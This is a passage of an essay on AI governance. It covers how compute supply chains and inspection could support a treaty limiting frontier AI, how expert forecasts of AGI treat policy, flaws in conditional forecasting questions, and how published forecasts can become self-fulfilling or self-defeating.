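| Frontier AI | Few chipmakers | Fairly easy at large sites, hard at small ones | Partial | Probably high |

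Four famous cases can't prove which condition matters most. None of the conditions was essential, since restraint partly held for nuclear weapons despite their military value and held for cloning even though many laboratories were capable of it. Detection seems to matter most where a government has a strong motive to cheat. Air sampling could not have revealed the Soviet germ programme, but it did reveal that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

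The strongest reason to think AI development can be restrained is that few companies supply the advanced chips it needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A group of governments that controlled this supply could follow the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and sell chips only to countries that accepted limits on training. This would put less pressure on China as China's own chips improved.

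### How large a site an inspector would have to find

Whether inspectors could detect cheating depends on the limit they enforced. Repeating Grok 4's training in six months would take about 80,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. If those chips used as much power per unit of computing capacity as the New Carlisle data centre does, they would draw about 126 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites or anyone with access to electricity records.

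Lower limits would be much harder to enforce. In six months, about 160 H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty while drawing only a quarter of a megawatt, which many ordinary buildings can supply. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could match Grok 4 with about 330 H100s after five years. In 2036, inspectors could therefore probably still find the largest training runs but might miss a small group reproducing the abilities of 2025 models.

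Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its owner is doing inside. Lifland warns that companies might do forbidden work on undeclared chips, and a government could do the same. If governments signed a treaty soon, they would at least have fewer chips to account for than if they waited.

### Substitutes, profits and military value

Frontier AI has only partial substitutes. Companies could earn more from the models they already have, and specialised systems could do much useful work in medicine or engineering without broader abilities. These substitutes might satisfy customers, as the replacements for CFCs did. They would do less for a company or an army that wants to be ahead of its rivals, because an older model gives no lead over a rival that also has it.

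AI also earns revenue at each stage of its development, which may be its largest difference from the four cases. Maas observes that abandoned technologies often needed years of investment before they produced anything useful, which gave opponents time to stop them. AI companies can sell each model while they build the next, so restraint means giving up income they could earn this year.

The military value of AI is harder to assess. Governments on both sides of the Pacific treat it as strategic, and Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that although military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, the fear of losing ground to an adversary is still powerful in domestic politics. Grace replies that a machine that would probably destroy its owner has no military value. If superintelligence were such a machine, and leaders knew it, competition would give nobody a reason to build it. But leaders don't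 agree that it is, and a government that thought its engineers could control the system would still want it. So the pressure to compete depends partly on beliefs about the risk, which new evidence could quickly change in either direction.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The third premise in the table, that someone will refuse to hold back, depends most on the United States and China. In September 2026 their governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

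On 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

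None of these steps limits what either country may build, though a channel for discussing incidents could still help the two governments avoid misunderstandings. Nuclear diplomacy offers only limited encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, a few months after Kennedy's forecast, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The treaty suited both countries because it limited the spread of a weapon they already had, whereas a ceiling on frontier AI would limit the United States and China themselves.

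### Eventual arrival, arrival by 2036 and the manner of arrival

The claim that people will eventually build very capable AI is fairly strong, provided that such AI is possible and research in general continues. To prevent it, people would have to hold back indefinitely, even as better chips and algorithms made it easier to build. But a forecaster would need further evidence about the speed of development and about politics to conclude that it will happen by 2036.

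Whether a capability will arrive within ten years regardless of policy depends on how close it already is. On recent trends, AI that can complete one-month tasks could arrive in 2027 or early 2028. Treaties have taken years longer to come into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect seven years after Kennedy warned about the spread of nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention about six years after the United States gave up its own programme, and the Montreal Protocol 15 years after chemists warned about damage to the ozone layer. At the same pace, an AI treaty would take effect between 2032 and 2041 counting from September 2026, or between 2029 and 2038 counting from 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. These examples make treaties look easier to achieve than they are, because governments concluded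 all three and many negotiations produce nothing.

One-month tasks are therefore close to effectively fixed. The arrival date of superintelligence, or of anything else that might otherwise come in the mid-2030s, depends on governance if Washington and Beijing have a real chance of reaching an agreement. A forecaster may still think that they will probably fail to agree and that superintelligence will arrive on schedule, but that is a judgement about two governments that could decide differently. Competition between them makes agreement harder but doesn't rule it out.

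Competition does the least to determine how a technology arrives. It may ensure that somebody builds the technology, but governments can still do a lot to influence how many countries have it, what those countries do with it and who inspects it. As Bostrom notes, obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945.

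## Expert forecasts and what they assume about policy

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking experts to estimate things that nobody can calculate, such as the chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty, or the year in which AI will outperform people at most work. The results usually reach the public as a single year. Two forecasts can give different years partly because only one of them allows for new laws.

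### How forecasters collect judgements

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Unlike a one-time survey, a panel questions the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can see who has changed their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first forecasts from one such panel, LEAP, which began with 339 experts. LEAP also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

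Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts from anyone, combine them and score them once the outcome is known. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A bet on 2040 in a real-money market locks up the bettor's money until then, which Sarma and colleagues list as one weakness of markets for long-range questions.

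In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The aim is usually agreement, but discussion doesn't always produce it. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured debate.

A published median doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts. Some of the disagreement may be about policy rather than technology, but researchers can't separate the two unless they ask experts what policies they assume.

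### What four well-known forecasts take for granted

AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A world war would clearly count as a disruption, but a treaty that halted large training runs might or might not. One researcher could therefore ignore the possibility of a treaty while another allowed for it, and their answers wouldn't show which of them had allowed for it.

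The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The forecast dates therefore apply to a world without binding limits on AI, and a treaty that delayed AI would not prove them wrong.

Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will arrive, without specifying what governments will do. Someone who expects it in 2031, but thinks a treaty could delay it until 2041, has to combine both possibilities in one forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the platform's definition as too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also thinks Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

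LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has two parts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the same post sets a different bar, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

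The institute states no assumption about policy, so LEAP's dates, like those on Metaculus, should include any delay that panellists expect from governments. LEAP's definition of AGI also requires the system to be "commercially available", which makes the date even more sensitive to policy. If a company built such a system but a regulator kept it off the market, or the company shelved it as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, AGI would not yet exist by that definition.

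| Forecast | Median year | When made | Treatment of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey: machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2023 | Assumes no major disruption to science |
| LEAP experts: most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | No assumption stated |
| LEAP superforecasters: same question | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | No assumption stated |
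| Metaculus: first general AI system | 2032 | July 2026 | Included in the date |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project: AGI | About 2030 | Late 2025 | Assumes the fastest feasible progress |

Of these rows, only the two from LEAP are directly comparable, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. Successive editions of the same survey can also be compared. The researchers' median forecast in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023.

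LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so it needs adjusting before it can be compared with the Metaculus date. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives about a 40% chance overall. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, the experts' 75% point, so the overall median falls in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it widens the gap with Metaculus to about 25 years.

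Policy assumptions probably explain little of that gap, since both forecasts leave policy open. They can't explain most of the 20 years between Kokotajlo's date and LEAP's 2050 either. A one-in-three chance of a treaty that delayed AGI by ten years would move a forecaster's expected date by only about three years. Definitions can matter much more. When AI Impacts asked the same researchers about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, 69 years later than for machines that outperform humans at every task.

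Small changes of wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. An early LEAP question asked what share of panellists would later agree that a given scenario had come about, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the scenario's probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why this was a mistake. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of very rapid progress and thinks that everyone will recognise it if it comes. The most likely outcome is that almost nobody will report rapid progress, so the expert might reasonably answer with a share near zero. The institute later corrected its wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI also depends on panellists' agreement, but it avoids the problem by asking for a probability.

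### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI's arrival until it arrives, but the dates given in some older predictions have passed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the forecast, though the data were limited. The 2023 AI Impacts median and the 2026 LEAP median were both 24 years away, within that range. That could be a coincidence, since the 2022 AI Impacts median was 38 years away.

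On short-range questions about test scores, experts have mostly underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, collected forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. On tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, AI scored far above what AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the most accurate.

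LEAP's panellists may be repeating the error. In April and May 2026 they forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn and reach about 12 by the end of December. The median expert gave only a 50% chance of it passing eight hours by 2030.

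A single early success is weaker evidence. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that AI has now solved one, it did so about 14 years before the deadline. That doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, though experts who expected a solution so soon would presumably have given a higher figure.

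These records support moving expert dates for near-term capabilities somewhat earlier. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because developers can train models to do well on a known test without making them equally useful at work.

### What European experts expected of governance

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked experts about rules instead of capabilities in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). In April 2024 they invited 203 people who worked on European AI policy, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round (16 April to 7 May), 19 answered the second (28 May to 18 June), and 12 answered both. Most were academics, think-tank and campaign staff, or officials of the European Commission and Parliament, and three came from industry.

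This was a policy Delphi, a variant designed to bring out the range of opinion on a policy rather than produce agreement. Ojanen and colleagues gave participants only general findings from the first round and let new people join the second. The results therefore don't show what the experts would have concluded after studying one another's answers.

In the first round, participants rated statements from 1 to 5 for how desirable and how probable they were. The table shows the averages.

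| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Safety concerns severely restrict larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over ten years | 1.67 | 4.18 |

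Of the 21 participants who rated the desirability of global AI governance, 18 wanted it, but only six of 22 thought it likely or very likely by 2030. One reason was that participants thought geopolitical rivalry made cooperation harder. They also doubted that the United Nations could act quickly or effectively enough.

The gap between 4.38 and 2.91 has no exact meaning, because a point of desirability isn't equivalent to a point of probability. But it counts against the common worry that experts predict what they hope for, since these experts predicted outcomes they feared. They could still have been too pessimistic, and a group with more people from industry might have wanted different outcomes.

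### Whether anyone can forecast AI governance well

Ojanen and colleagues say that later events have borne out several of their findings, including the lack of concrete safety restrictions on large models. This is a modest success, because most proposed restrictions never become law and a forecast that little will happen is usually right. The statement was also vague. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from most users for less than three weeks, and people could argue about whether that was a severe restriction. The statement's average rating of 2.68 isn't a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score.

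The participants' views on implementation have proved more accurate. When asked what would keep EU rules up to date, they rated resources for enforcement highest, at an average of 4.44, and the legal definition of AI lower, at 3.61. They rated the standards process lower still, at 3.56, although late technical standards were part of the reason the EU has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

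Few forecasts of AI laws and treaties have been scored, although laws are well suited to scoring because they have dates and published texts. A forecaster who in early 2025 gave a 90% chance that the EU AI Act's high-risk duties would start on time in August 2026 would have earned a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one who said 50% (lower is better).

Even a long track record might not show which forecasters understand rare events. Suppose that legislators introduce 20 bills to restrict AI and pass one. A forecaster who gave each bill a 5% chance would have an average Brier score of 0.0475, while one who called them all impossible would average 0.05. Their scores are almost the same, but they disagree about whether governance could change the trend. That disagreement matters more to a ten-year forecast than the 19 bills that failed.

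In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panellists estimate how likely a major government is to restrict the release of an AI model. The US order of June 2026 was roughly this kind of restriction, though whether it counts will depend on the question's exact terms.

### Conditional questions and their flaw

Policymakers want to know what their decisions would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a policymaker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would raise or lower that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, such as how an AI timeline would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

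The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of experts on whether various events would concentrate frontier AI capabilities in fewer hands or spread them more widely. Of the experts, 53% said that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate them, and 43% said the same of a binding international treaty, a figure the council found surprising. Experts who agreed that a treaty was coming might therefore still disagree about its effect on who has advanced AI.

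Governments may sign a treaty because AI is advancing fast, just as they may impose a compute ceiling for that reason. Conditional questions can therefore mislead even if every forecaster answers perfectly. The invented figures below show how much this can matter. The milestone could be any AI capability reached by 2036.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this rate of progress | 0.5 | 0.5 |
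| Chance that a treaty follows | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the milestone without a treaty | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of the milestone with a treaty | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible futures, progress is fast in 50 and slow in 50. Governments sign a treaty in 20 of the fast futures and five of the slow ones, so most of the 25 futures with a treaty are fast. AI reaches the milestone in 12 of those 20 fast futures and one of the five slow ones, so the forecast conditional on a treaty is 13 out of 25, or 52%.

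Of the 75 futures without a treaty, 30 are fast and 45 are slow. AI reaches the milestone in 27 of the fast futures and, on average, 13.5 of the slow ones, so the forecast conditional on no treaty is 40.5 out of 75, or 54%. A minister who saw 52% and 54% would conclude the treaty hardly matters.

Now suppose governments signed the treaty in all 100 futures. AI would reach the milestone in 40 of them (30 with fast progress and 10 with slow). If governments never signed it, AI would reach the milestone in 60 of them (45 with fast progress and 15 with slow). The treaty therefore lowers the probability by 20 percentage points. The conditional forecasts differ by only two points because governments mostly sign the treaty when progress is fast, and fast progress also makes the milestone more likely.

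A slightly stronger link between fast progress and a treaty can reverse the apparent effect. If the chance of a treaty under fast progress were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the conditional forecasts would be 53% with a treaty and 51% without one, and the treaty would seem to promote AI progress. The forecasts can also exaggerate the treaty's effect, because governments might find it easier to promise restraint when AI is disappointing and they have little to give up. If the chances of a treaty were 0.1 under fast progress and 0.4 under slow progress, the forecasts would be 28% with a treaty and 66% without one, a gap nearly twice the true difference.

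### Ways to ask a better question

One remedy is to ask about fast and slow progress separately. The forecasts are then 90% without a treaty and 60% with one if progress is fast, and 30% and 20% if it is slow. Weighting the two cases equally gives the right answer, 60% without a treaty and 40% with one. LEAP already asks many of its risk questions under specified scenarios for AI progress. If forecasters also estimate the chance of government action in each scenario, like the 0.4 and 0.1 in the example, readers can calculate how badly a simple conditional question would mislead.

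This method needs four forecasts instead of two, and some of them cover unlikely cases. A treaty follows slow progress in only five futures out of 100, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about that case. The organisers must also measure progress before the treaty. If governments signed in 2028 and the organisers sorted futures by the state of AI in 2032, they would hide any effect the treaty had in those four years. The method also corrects only for the differences it includes. A serious accident could make a treaty more likely and companies more cautious, and sorting by the rate of progress would not correct for that.

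Randomising removes such hidden differences. A regulator with too few inspectors could draw lots to decide which AI developers to audit first, then compare the audited companies with the rest. Governments can't test a treaty this way because there is no comparable world without the treaty. The audit comparison can also fail if companies that haven't been audited behave better because they might be next.

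A government could also commit to settling a small share of its decisions by lottery. Forecasters would then predict the outcome of each option on the condition that the lottery chose it, so the choice would reveal nothing about the state of the world. If an even lottery between two options settled 5% of decisions, 97.5% of these forecasts would never count, which weakens the incentive to make them carefully. The lottery would also sometimes pick the worse option. If each such mistake cost $1 billion, and officials would otherwise have chosen correctly, the cost averaged over all decisions would be $25 million per decision. Officials would also find it hard to defend a serious mistake made by lottery.

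An easier method is to ask forecasters what would happen if governments adopted a treaty in January 2028 for reasons unrelated to AI progress. This is the right question for judging whether a trend depends on governance, but nobody can score the answers, because real governments' reasons will be related to AI progress. Forecasters could also wait until just before the decision, when they will already know whether progress has been fast and will learn less about it from governments' decision to sign. But by then, companies will already have ordered chips and chosen data center sites for the next few years.

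## When a forecast changes the policy it depends on

A published forecast can change the thing it forecasts, an effect called reflexivity. A minister who reads that AI will probably cause a disaster may act to prevent one, which makes the forecast look wrong. Yet forecasters who estimate what a treaty would change usually assume that their own figures don't affect whether governments sign it.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't repay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their savings and ruin it within days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", though most writers now say "self-defeating", because people who hear the prediction change their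 behaviour and so prevent the predicted event.

Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts both leave misleading evidence. Someone whose false rumour caused a bank run can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right, and critics of a warning that prevented a disaster can point out that the disaster never came. Astronomers don't have this problem because, as Merton notes, predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit.

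### Moore's law as an industry target

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He projected the trend ten years ahead, from about 60 components to about 64,000, and it held better than he had imagined, he recalled in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

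The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, later turned Moore's law from a prediction into a plan by using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues say this helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their spending. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and factories, often from different companies, and a supplier will invest more readily if it expects the others to be ready in the same year.

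Gordon Moore called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy in one respect. "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive," he said, so they put in the effort. He thought the curve had also helped his Japanese rivals, who became formidable once they could see where memory chips were heading. Staying on the curve was expensive, and he put the industry's research spending at $20–30 billion a year.

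It is hard to tell how much of the progress in computer chips happened because the industry treated Moore's law as a target. The trend held for its first decade, when the prediction was little more than a magazine article. Moore then had to slow the predicted rate to match what engineers could do, so the technology also shaped the forecast. Mollick (2006) finds that the law's record is less impressive than its reputation. Solar panels also improved at a fairly steady rate for decades without such a famous target. The chip industry's roadmaps probably made progress faster or more regular, but they don't seem to have created it.

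A trend that companies sustain in this way can still be effectively fixed, because each company has a strong reason to keep up as long as its rivals do. But the trend's direction is more certain than its rate. If all the large chipmakers had expected a doubling every three years, each could have spent less without falling behind, and the slower forecast might also have come true. A production quota on AI chips could therefore slow progress by more than its direct effect if it convinced suppliers that the next generation would come late.

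### How a forecast can come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) replied with a model of commodity prices. Herbert Simon made a similar argument that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that at least one forecast can remain correct after publication, provided that the outcome stays within a bounded range and responds continuously to the forecast.

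Let p be the published probability of a serious AI accident by 2036, and let R(p) be the actual probability once people have reacted to p. The forecast comes true if

p = R(p)

R(p) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. The difference R(p) − p is therefore zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must be zero at some p from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that p is correct.

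Suppose, for example, that

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose the risk is 60% if forecasters predict no danger, and each ten-point increase in the forecast leads people to take precautions that lower the risk by five points. A forecast p is then accurate if p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. If forecasters publish 40%, people take precautions that reduce the risk from 60% to 40%.

Forecasters who don't know the formula could still get there by repeatedly publishing the risk that followed their last forecast.

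| Round | Published forecast | Risk after the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.25% |
| 5 | 41.25% | 39.4% |

Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 40% by −0.5, the slope of R, so the forecasts alternate above and below 40% and get closer each time. If R is a straight line, the forecasts converge whenever its slope is between −1 and 1. If people react more strongly than that, each forecast lands farther from 40% than the last.

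If no policy that a forecast could prompt would change a trend much, government reactions have little effect on the slope of R. Self-defeating forecasts are therefore mainly a problem for trends that depend on governance. Moore's law could still influence chip progress because the reaction came mostly from companies.

In practice, forecasters rarely know R. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that they would have to know how people form their expectations, including how far they believe the forecast, so they might never find the correct figure even if one exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

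### When no single number is correct

A government with a strict rule can also make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose it acts only if the published risk is at least 30%, and the risk is 50% without action and 10% with it.

If forecasters publish anything below 30%, the government does nothing and the risk is 50%. If they publish 30% or more, the government acts and the risk is 10%. No published number matches the risk that follows. The 1954 result doesn't apply because the risk jumps from 50% to 10% at the threshold.

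Publishing both conditional figures solves the problem, because "50% without action, 10% with it" stays correct whatever the government does. The government would then have to base its rule on the risk without action, which in this case would lead it to act. The two figures must describe the effect of the action itself, because the circumstances in which governments choose to act can bias ordinary conditional forecasts.

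A single number can also work if the government acts only half the time when the forecast is exactly 30%. The risk is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, which matches the published forecast. A government is unlikely to decide at random, but forecasters' uncertainty about its threshold for acting can have the same effect. If they think the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 40%, a published forecast of 30% has an even chance of triggering action, so 30% is again their correct overall estimate.

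But they could not find that figure by publishing the latest risk each time. Between 20% and 40%, each extra point in the forecast now lowers the expected risk by two points (a slope of −2). Starting from 35%, the forecasts go to 20%, then 50%, then 10%, and then alternate between 50% and 10% indefinitely. Moving only halfway to the new figure each time would work. The forecasts would go from 35% to 27.5%, then 31.25%, and eventually settle at 30%.

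Some AI policy proposals use thresholds. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest specifying in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and intervening once it passes that point. If the threshold were a forecast of the risk after the government had responded, it could create the same contradiction. A threshold based on a measurement avoids this. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, and publishing the measured share wouldn't make it false. But companies might understate it to avoid the consequences.

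### A stable forecast may not have the best score

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same problem in machine learning, where organisations act on a model's predictions and so change the data they later collect. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They distinguish a stable model from an optimal one. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once people have reacted to that model, and Risk for the average prediction error. The stable settings θ_S and the optimal settings θ_O satisfy

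θ_S = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

θ_O = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable model, θ_S, has the lowest error when the bank compares all models on the data that θ_S produces. If the bank retrains it on those data, it gets the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest error when the bank also accounts for how each model would change the data.

A forecaster can improve a score by making the world easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. But the optimal forecast, the one with the lowest average squared error, is 75%. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then 72.5%, but it also makes the outcomes slightly less random,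 and the error falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

The gain can be far larger with a strict policy threshold. If the government always acts on a forecast of 30% or more, no stable forecast exists, but 30% is still optimal. That forecast reduces the risk to 10% and has an expected Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better), while the best forecast below the threshold scores about 0.29. The forecaster gets the best score by overstating the final risk threefold. The public benefits too in this case, but Merton's rumour-monger could earn a perfect score by declaring that the bank was certain to fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing errors by changing the outcome "steering", as opposed to learning.

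Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction the model should move. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When a forecaster publishes one probability and scores it by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the example with R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, ε is 0.5, so the error halved each time.

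This guarantee is of limited use for ten-year AI forecasts. A bank can retrain its model every month on thousands of loans, but forecasters will observe only one outcome for 2036. The theory also assumes that people always react the same way to the same model, but politicians may well take less notice of a third warning than of the first.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect. In the best-known example, data from the 1950s and 1960s suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and companies expected inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

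Lucas's point applies even if nobody publishes a forecast, and it limits what forecasters can conclude about new AI policies. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used data from years when no government capped training runs to estimate how the time horizon responds to compute. Under a cap, companies would have a much stronger reason to make their algorithms efficient, so the horizon might grow faster than the old relation implies. Chinese developers seem to have reacted to export controls this way. Estimates of how long a cap would delay AI, including Larsen and Dean's one-year figure, have the same weakness.

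Engineering relations should hold better than behavioural ones when policy changes. What the law permits affects how much a company spends on its next model, but not how many operations a given training run takes. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, so Lucas's objection applies to the trend as a whole.

### What AI forecasts have influenced

A forecast and a policy can appear in the same month without one causing the other. A forecast probably influenced a decision if the official or executive who made it gave the forecast as the reason and no other event explains the decision equally well. No AI forecast has clearly met both conditions yet, although some have reached powerful people.

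*AI 2027* is the best example. Douthat interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in the New York Times in May 2025 (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

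None of this shows a change of policy. The subcommittee was already investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face by the time of the testimony, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, so senators had another reason to hold a hearing. More than a year after Vance read *AI 2027*, the president still opposed binding rules on AI.

Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting models based on compute increasingly shape investment in AI. This is plausible, because anyone who finances a data centre has to rely on some forecast of demand, but the example they develop is Moore's law rather than an AI investment. Spending plans can also shape forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans, so if later spending matched their projection, that would not show that the projection had encouraged the spending.

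Pessimistic financial forecasts may have had more effect. Neocloud shares fell in the week of Gartner's warning about AI investment. If such warnings lead lenders to charge more, some data centres that would otherwise have repaid their debts could fail, as Merton's bank did. But many other things unsettled investors that autumn, so nobody can say how much of the later rise in borrowing costs came from Gartner's forecast.

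### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists called for slower AI development and government action, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. These calls rested on forecasts, but few of the forecasts included a probability that anyone could score against the outcome.

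Warnings about AI had a clear effect on what politicians discussed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) links the alarm in Congress to warnings from people inside Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that dozens of lawmakers were promoting AI proposals that week, and quotes policy adviser Sam Silverman, who said most politicians had never heard from a researcher before.

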